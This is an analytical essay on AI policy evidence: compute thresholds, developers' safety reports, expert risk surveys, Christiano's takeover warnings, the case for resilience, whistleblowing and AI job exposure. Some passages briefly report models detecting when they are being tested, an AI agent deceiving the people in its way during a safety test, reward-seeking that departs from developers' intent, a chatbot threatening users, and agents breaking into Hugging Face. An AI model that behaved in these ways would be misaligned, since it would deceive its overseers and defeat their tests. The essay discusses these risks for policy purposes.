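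President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but California later adopted its threshold of 10^26 operations. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, had combined that threshold with a training cost of over $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that smaller models could be just as dangerous, and asked for expert advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and advised lawmakers to allow for replacing the measure itself as well as the number. The law that followed, SB 53, used 10^26 again and reserved its heaviest duties for companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue.

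Computation is an imprecise proxy for capability, which is itself an imprecise proxy for danger. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, a model that needed 10^26 operations to train in 2023 would need only about 4 × 10^24 in 2026, below both thresholds. Bengio and colleagues raised the further problem that developers increasingly improve results by letting a model compute for longer when it answers a question, which thresholds based on training don't count.

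A fixed compute threshold can also cover more models than regulators expected. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had counted over 30 models above the European threshold, so the threshold no longer singled out the few most advanced. But regulators can apply a compute threshold before a model exists, and it spares universities and small firms that cannot afford that much computation. These are good reasons for using a threshold to decide which developers must run safety tests, although it is a poor guide to which models are dangerous.

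### Developers' safety reports

Developers usually publish a "system card" with a new model, describing its training, its limits and the results of safety tests. In 2025, twelve companies also published or updated general plans for managing severe risks. These documents give governments information they would struggle to discover themselves. That year, for example, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

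"Could not rule out" means that the tests failed to show the models were safe. A hurried reader could easily mistake it for a finding that a novice had succeeded with a model's help.

AI companies choose much of what they test and publish. Bengio and colleagues found that these companies often withhold details of their training data and have more capable models in-house than the public can use. The UN's Scientific Panel on AI reported that the companies largely design the safety tests, and that government experts mainly receive the results the companies choose to share. Drug companies also run most of the trials of their own products, but regulators set standards for those trials and can demand the underlying data.

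AI companies have a conflict of interest when they test their own models, because a company that delays a release for more tests may lose customers to one that does not. Their safety reports are therefore most convincing when they contain something the company would rather not admit. For example, developers' own tests helped to show that models can sometimes detect when they are being tested, which casts doubt on their other results. Admissions of danger are harder to interpret, because a company that calls its model dangerously capable is also advertising its abilities.

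The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 now require some of this reporting. That makes it harder for companies to stay silent, but governments still need their own testers to check whether the disclosures are accurate.

### Probabilities of catastrophe

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences, about 15 percent of those it contacted. It asked randomly chosen groups of respondents slightly different questions about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment.

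| Cause and period in the question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI, no time limit | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

A journalist could accurately report a risk of one in twenty or nearly one in five from the same survey. The answers are also inconsistent. The median estimate for extinction from losing control of AI was twice the median for extinction from AI advances of any kind, although the second risk includes the first and so must be at least as likely.

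Wording had an even larger effect on the survey's timelines. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date for a 50 percent chance moved to 2116.

Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament had months to debate and revise their estimates. The median AI expert still put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, while the median for forecasters with strong records was 0.38 percent. The institute also surveyed American college graduates. Those who answered in percentages gave a median of 2 percent. Others answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing the odds of some rare events, and their median was about 1 in 30 million. Experts have probably thought about the question more and may be less easily swayed,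 but the result shows that a stated percentage can mean very little.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists then both at Princeton, argued in 2024 that estimates of the risk of extinction from AI were too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire from records of past fires, and an engineer can use physics to estimate when a bridge will fail. Forecasters of extinction from AI have no such records and no accepted theory, so they can rely only on judgement. It is also hard to tell whose judgement is good. If one forecaster puts the risk at 10 percent a year and another at 1 percent, both expect a year without a catastrophe, so such a year does little to show which of them is right.

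Defenders of the estimates can reply that a government cannot avoid judging the risk by refusing to give a number, because doing nothing makes sense only if the risk is small or no policy would help. Rough numbers are sometimes enough to make a decision. Suppose a catastrophe would cost a country the equivalent of 50 years' income, and a safety rule would cut its probability by a tenth. If the probability is 10 percent, the rule is worth half a year's income. If it is 0.4 percent, the rule is worth 2 percent of a year's income. A rule that costs 1 percent of a year's income is worthwhile in both cases, but a pause in AI development that reduces the risk by the same amount and costs 10 percent is worthwhile only in the first. If the probability is 1 in 30 million, neither policy is worthwhile.

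The forecasters' disagreement therefore matters more for expensive policies than for cheap ones. This calculation also assumes that the rule would cut the risk by a tenth, which is another guess.

### The warnings of November 2026

In November 2026 Paul Christiano opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by saying that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. Christiano helped develop the standard method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, and had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals would control events, and that people would be as powerless to stop them as one person would be against the American military. *Driverless* (Wells 2026) reports that he put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible.

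A week later Christiano told a podcast that the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". The headline of Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026) presented this comparison as an estimate. On a proportional scale, the midpoint between 1 and 10 percent is about 3 percent, so someone who believed the risk was 4 percent could have said the same thing. Christiano also said the risk would be significantly above 10 percent if developers raced ahead without precautions.

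Wells's subtitle went further, with the claim that AI "will probably kill most of us". In the passage Wells quoted, Christiano said that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. The most likely cause of death need not be a probable one. Cancer is the leading cause of death in Canada but accounts for only about a quarter of deaths.

The reasoning behind the warning does not depend on the exact number. In *'Sock puppets'*, Field (2026) reported that Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton jointly argued that training rewards a model for answers people rate highly, which is different from giving it people's goals. They argued that a more capable model can find more ways to get the reward without doing what its developers intended, and that people will find this harder to notice. Christiano cited a safety test in which an AI agent had deceived the people standing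 in its way. Hinton compared human supervision of a much more intelligent system to a five-year-old supervising an adult.

Christiano wanted developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect them from theft, which he thought might take six to 12 months. He argued that without this protection, an adversary could steal the developers' methods and race ahead if they later slowed down for safety. He stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen and admitted that few people shared his view.

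### The case for resilience

The same month, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) took a different position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They called AI transformative and expected it to keep improving quickly, but argued that people and organizations would change more slowly, which would slow its effects. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials will still take years unless governments reform them.

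They wanted many kinds of defence for safety and thought the most neglected was resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. If, as they expect, many people will have access to highly capable models, making a few companies' models safe won't be enough. A hospital that can keep working after its computers fail is better protected whether a criminal, a faulty program or an AI agent caused the failure.

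Christiano interprets recent progress differently from Kapoor and colleagues. He was impressed by hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between such tasks, where success is easy to verify, and open-ended work. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. They plan to repeat the test with newer models, and the results may narrow this part of the disagreement.

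They also differ on how much institutions can slow AI down. The argument from clinical trials is persuasive for new medicines and probably for many jobs, because a company needs permission, money and trained staff to change how it works. It is less persuasive for an AI takeover. An AI system that deceives people or breaks into computers can act without a regulator's approval, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face showed. Institutions would need working defences to slow such a system, and those also take time to build.

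Better evidence might not settle what to do in the meantime. Christiano would accept a delay in AI's benefits because a takeover might be irreversible. Kapoor and colleagues agree that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they warn that protecting existing institutions for their own sake can block improvements, such as self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. Resilience may come too late if Christiano is right about the timing, but if he is wrong, a long pause would delay useful medicines for little gain in safety. Better security at AI companies is compatible with both positions.

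Other scholars reject the terms of this debate. In *AI as Social Technology*, a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi traced the idea of superintelligence to 1990s science fiction and called its continuing influence on debate "a scandal". Hardly anyone would hold the average of such different views.

### What experts widely agree on

There is no single expert consensus on AI risk, but there is broad agreement on some narrower claims. Hinton and Narayanan were both senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report, and Kapoor and Bommasani were in its writing group. The report does not necessarily represent each contributor's views, but these of its findings are also close to those of the UN panel:

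- AI is improving quickly, especially in mathematics and programming.
- Criminals already use it for fraud and cyberattacks.
- Tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave afterwards.
- Developers cannot guarantee that a model will follow its instructions.
- Governments know much less about the most capable models than the companies that build them.

None of these claims is an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is or when it might happen. But they support independent testing and incident reporting, which a government could require without first choosing between Christiano's forecast and a much lower one.

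## What AI policy advice can learn from the education case

The table compares the World Bank's education advice with current advice on AI policy.

| | World Bank education advice | AI policy advice |
|---|---|---|
| Who produces the evidence | Bank staff, consultants and academic economists | AI companies, research groups, universities and government institutes |
| Who pays for it | The Bank, other donors and universities | AI companies, governments and charities |
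| How far the number is from the decision | Past pupils' pay stands in for the effect of a new school | Test scores and expert judgement stand in for what happens when people use AI |
| How soon errors show | Decades, because pupils have to grow up first | Months for test scores, years for jobs, perhaps too late for a catastrophe |
| What happens to dissent | Managers overruled it, and little of it reached ministers | Staff speak publicly, but some risk their jobs or shares |
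| Cost of trusting a weak claim | Too few good secondary schools and universities | Useless rules, delayed benefits or false reassurance |
| Cost of ignoring a sound claim | Children who never learn to read | Harm that governments could have prevented, some of it irreversible |

In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues drew lessons for AI from the early internet, tobacco and the energy industry, but warned that no two cases are entirely parallel. The comparison with the World Bank and the lessons below are this section's own inferences from the two histories. None of the AI researchers cited has tested the comparison.

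People dispute claims about AI in public, as Christiano and Kapoor did in November 2026, and no single lender makes governments adopt either view. But a minister in a poor country may hear mainly from interested parties. In *There is no randomising a technological revolution* (2026), Oliver Hanney of the development economics site VoxDev lists the likely advisers: the World Bank, which may be the country's lender, AI companies looking for future revenue, rival foreign governments, and consultancies with expensive systems to sell. Hanney asks which of them would tell a minister not to borrow for data centres and to wait a few years for cheaper models.

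Researchers can also correct some errors about AI much faster. They can test a new model within days of its release, whereas a 1957 survey from Venezuela was still raising the Latin American average return in 1980. Fast testing doesn't help with questions that take longer to answer, such as whether clerks will lose their jobs.

The largest difference between the two cases is that some harms from AI could be permanent. A government that neglects its universities can restore their budgets later, although the students who missed out will have lost those years. If an AI takeover is possible, governments might have no chance to correct a mistake, so the education case can't justify always waiting for stronger evidence.

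### How much evidence to demand

A stricter standard of evidence would have improved the World Bank's advice, but an industry can also demand stricter evidence to protect itself from regulation. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes how tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation by calling for more research. It quotes a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence".

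They also argue that the existing evidence on AI is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. A technology can also look safe until it fails, like the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. A ban on releasing a certain kind of model is a substantive rule, while a duty to register large models or report accidents is a process rule. Weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to introduce reporting duties straight away, because they would produce the missing evidence. Casper and colleagues list 15 measures of this kind. In their February 2025 comparison,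 the European Union fully met nine of them, and Britain and the United States one each.

They expect companies to complain about the burden, and reply that the largest developers had already promised to do much of this work. Reporting duties can also have a less obvious drawback. If a regulator asks only for reports on catastrophic risks, its staff may give too little attention to fraud or job losses, much as borrowing ministries came to see their schools in the World Bank's terms.

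Casper and colleagues aimed part of their criticism at a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, who wanted a high standard of evidence before governments made "highly committal" policy. Five of the 17, including a vice president at Meta and co-founders of technology companies, had company ties that the article did not disclose. These ties are a reason to check the argument carefully, but they don't make it wrong. A more useful question is whether people who want more evidence also support measures that would produce it.

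By 2025 Bommasani and a larger group of co-authors were recommending more testing before release, more disclosure by companies, monitoring of harm after release, and legal protection for outside researchers. The California report made similar proposals. It also counted prediction as evidence, since people can know a nuclear weapon would cause extensive harm without seeing one explode. Both sides therefore support many of the same process rules and differ mainly over how much evidence a costly restriction needs.

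Hanney worries that development economists have become so used to careful experiments that they avoid the largest questions about AI, and that their trials may describe obsolete tools by the time a journal publishes them. Technologists who know little about poor countries have filled the gap. The forecast *AI 2027*, for example, predicted an end to poverty by 2029 in both its scenarios, including the one in which AI later wipes out humanity. Hanney wants economists to publish ideas they are only 70 to 80 percent sure of. Readers of his essay replied that several African writers were already covering the subject.

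Psacharopoulos gave advice before the evidence was complete, roughly as Hanney recommends, and he acknowledged some of the doubts. The harm came mostly from the Bank and its borrowers later using his numbers without mentioning those doubts. If economists are right three times out of four, a minister can use their ideas but needs to know that one in four will be wrong.

### Separating the number from the advice

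The World Bank had better evidence for its estimates of the return to schooling in general than for its ranking of school levels or its spending advice. Advisers on AI should present the evidence for an estimate, a ranking and a recommendation separately. Suppose a developer reports that a new model completes half of a set of hacking tasks, calls it more dangerous than the previous model, and recommends restricting it. The score may be accurate, but the ranking depends on whether the tasks resemble real attacks, and the recommendation depends on how much the model would also help defenders.

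The same adviser can still give a busy official all three steps on one page, rather than leaving them to work out the policy alone. The page must show where the evidence becomes weaker. These distinctions are harder to keep when someone shortens the text, as the World Bank's press release on AI and jobs showed, so researchers should approve the press release as well as the report.

Advisers should also publish how their results change with the main assumptions. But policymakers tend to ignore margins of error, and lobbyists can quote whichever end of a range suits them. Advisers can reduce both problems by stating how far an assumption would have to shift to change the decision. Bennell's figures for Uganda, for example, imply that the return to primary schooling stays above 10 percent unless a child's work is worth more than about 38 percent of an unschooled adult's wage. A minister can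 use that threshold because someone who knows Ugandan farms can judge whether a child's work is worth that much.

### Who should review the evidence

Organizations that sell AI, or lend money for it, should not have the final say on what the evidence shows, but other organizations have interests too. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 comments sent to American federal agencies about AI. The researchers expected businesses to cite themselves more often than others did, but no type of organization clearly stood out. Thirty-eight of the 779 commenters made 55 percent of the self-citations, and those 38 included 13 civil society groups and nine universities.

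In comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Tran and colleagues' figures show that about 40 percent of the research papers universities cited were their own, compared with 16 percent for businesses. This contradicts their conclusion that businesses were the most likely to refer to their own research. A professor who cites a colleague in another department has less of a conflict than a bank that cites its own policy papers. Even so, conflict-of-interest rules should cover universities and campaign groups as well as companies.

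*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) suggests that NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, should build consensus among experts. The International AI Safety Report summarizes evidence, but Bommasani wants a separate process for experts to work out what they agree on. His model is the UN's climate panel. Governments and other organizations nominate experts for it, and a committee chooses among them for expertise and balance. The panel's authors discuss their disagreements instead of voting, and they can record dissent. They also use terms with set probabilities, so that "likely" means at least 66 percent. Under such rules, the division chiefs who opposed the World Bank's 1995 paper could have put their objections in it.

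Bommasani acknowledges that NeurIPS relies on the AI industry for much of its funding and many of its attendees, but thinks it could manage the resulting conflicts of interest. Another problem is that members of one profession can agree and still be wrong, as the economists who promoted rates of return were. The more than 16,000 people who attended NeurIPS in 2024 are well placed to judge what AI models can do, but most of them know little about whether Kenya should retrain its clerks.

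*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force has ordered developers of the most advanced models to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. An auditor that the developer can replace has a reason to be lenient. Under three bills in Congress, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up its own system of evaluations, and the government could block dangerous models.

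If reviewers had no contact with AI companies, they would lose access to the people who know the models best. But they can use a company's data without letting the company decide the result. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends letting reviewers report "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding, so that a company can't pass by withholding information.

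Reviewers also need to know who benefits from a recommendation. Before the research organization RAND approved *AI Security Priorities* (2026), its reviewers read a statement of the authors' financial interests and judged whether these had influenced the advice. Disclosure is less effective at revealing bias that comes from strong beliefs. An economist can trust rates of return too much, or a researcher can be certain that AI is harmless or that it will kill everyone, without having a financial interest to declare.

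### Protecting dissent

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and left the industry, accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon thought their safety work was too weak for the competitive pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He thought this because researchers who saw the dangers carried on for fear that a rival would overtake them.

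Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed the next day while keeping his job. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

David Robinson, who had overseen the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's model launches, also resigned, and in October he explained why in *The Atlantic*. According to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), he objected to releasing systems first and strengthening safeguards after problems emerged, and wanted precautions more like those in nuclear power and aviation. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

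Robinson and Hubinger had worked on safety inside these companies, so their statements are good evidence of how the companies operate, but weaker evidence of the chance of catastrophe, which nobody can observe from inside a company. The public also hears less from employees who think the precautions are adequate.

In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company, though OpenAI backed down after press coverage. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that existing law does little to help AI researchers who speak out. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect employees who report lawbreaking, but many of the risks that worry AI researchers come from conduct that is still legal. California included whistleblower protections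 in its AI safety law, SB 53, but late amendments narrowed who qualifies, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

Companies have good reasons to keep some things secret, because a leak could help criminals or a rival copy a dangerous model. When OpenAI parted with three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026, it said they had broken its rules, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that they had allegedly given confidential company information to an outside AI safety organization. These accounts don't show whether the researchers were warning about a danger.

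A law could let employees take concerns like these to a government office that can keep secrets, and could stop companies from punishing anyone who does so in good faith. An internal complaints procedure would not be enough, as the World Bank's division chiefs found in 1995.

### Local evidence and review dates

A government should look for local evidence before it acts on a claim about jobs or schools. The average return to education across Africa was a poor guide to the return in any one country, and early studies of AI and employment have found different results in Denmark and the United States. But governments don't need to repeat every test themselves. A model that can find flaws in software can do so in Nairobi as well as in London, so Kenya could rely on British safety tests and check only whether the model's safeguards work in Swahili.

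Local studies can be slow, and a ministry can't wait five years for a trial of a tool that will be out of use by then. Hanney suggests quicker descriptive work, such as tracking how many people use AI, what it costs them and how well it performs in local languages. A statistics office could add a few questions to its regular labour survey. The answers could show that a forecast from abroad was badly wrong, even though they couldn't establish what AI had caused.

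Lawmakers should also write a review date into each rule and list events that would trigger an earlier review. The World Bank's advice on primary schooling had no such date. At the current pace, the length of the software tasks AI can complete grows about tenfold a year, so reviewing rules on AI capabilities every year would not be excessive. Triggers for an earlier review could include a serious accident, or a model passing a test years before lawmakers expected. Bommasani and colleagues warn that early design choices can persist long after their risks become clear, as happened with the internet, which is a good reason to include the review from the start.

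Frequent reviews make planning harder for companies and give lobbyists repeated chances to weaken a rule. Lawmakers can limit both problems by deciding in advance what happens if they fail to agree at a review. A safeguard against irreversible harm should stay in force until they replace it, while a retraining subsidy can expire.

### Exposure scores and jobs in a poor country

Suppose a labour minister in a country with 10 million workers wants to retrain clerks because of AI. If the country matches the World Bank's average for low- and middle-income countries, 4.5 percent of its jobs, or 450,000, are highly exposed to AI. The exposure scores support the claim that clerks are more exposed than farmers, but they don't show how many clerks will lose their jobs or whether retraining would help them.

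The answer depends partly on who adopts AI. Suppose 400,000 of the exposed jobs are with domestic employers and the other 50,000 are with foreign clients, in call centres or online freelancing. If AI spreads to a tenth of the domestic jobs and employers cut a third of those, about 13,000 people lose their jobs. If the foreign clients replace half of the work they send abroad, another 25,000 do. Export workers then account for nearly two thirds of the losses, though they hold only a ninth of the exposed jobs. If AI instead spreads to half of the domestic jobs and employers still cut a third of those, about 67,000 domestic workers lose their jobs and account for most of the losses.

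Hanney fears that workers who sell services abroad from countries such as Pakistan and the Philippines will be among the first to lose their jobs to AI. Slow adoption at home doesn't protect them, because their customers live in richer countries. The minister should therefore find out how many people do this work before choosing whom to retrain. Call centre companies and freelancing websites could probably supply a rough count within weeks.

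A national university could check the calculation. The World Bank might lend money for the retraining programme, and an AI company might sell software for it, so neither should be the only reviewer. Ministry officials who doubt the figures should be able to attach their objections to the advice the minister reads.

Cash support for anyone who loses a job would help whichever forecast proved right. But as Hanney points out, many people in poor countries already fall outside the safety net, and their governments can't tax the profits of foreign AI companies to extend it. The minister could begin with a small scheme, review it after a year, and expand it sooner if call centre employment fell by a tenth.

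By then some workers would already have gone months without help. To reduce that risk, the minister could start retraining a few thousand call centre workers now, choosing them by lottery if more applied than the programme could take. Comparing their later pay with that of applicants who missed out would show whether the training worked. The exposure scores are good enough to decide where to run this trial, but closing school courses because of them would be much like cutting a university's budget because of a regional average.
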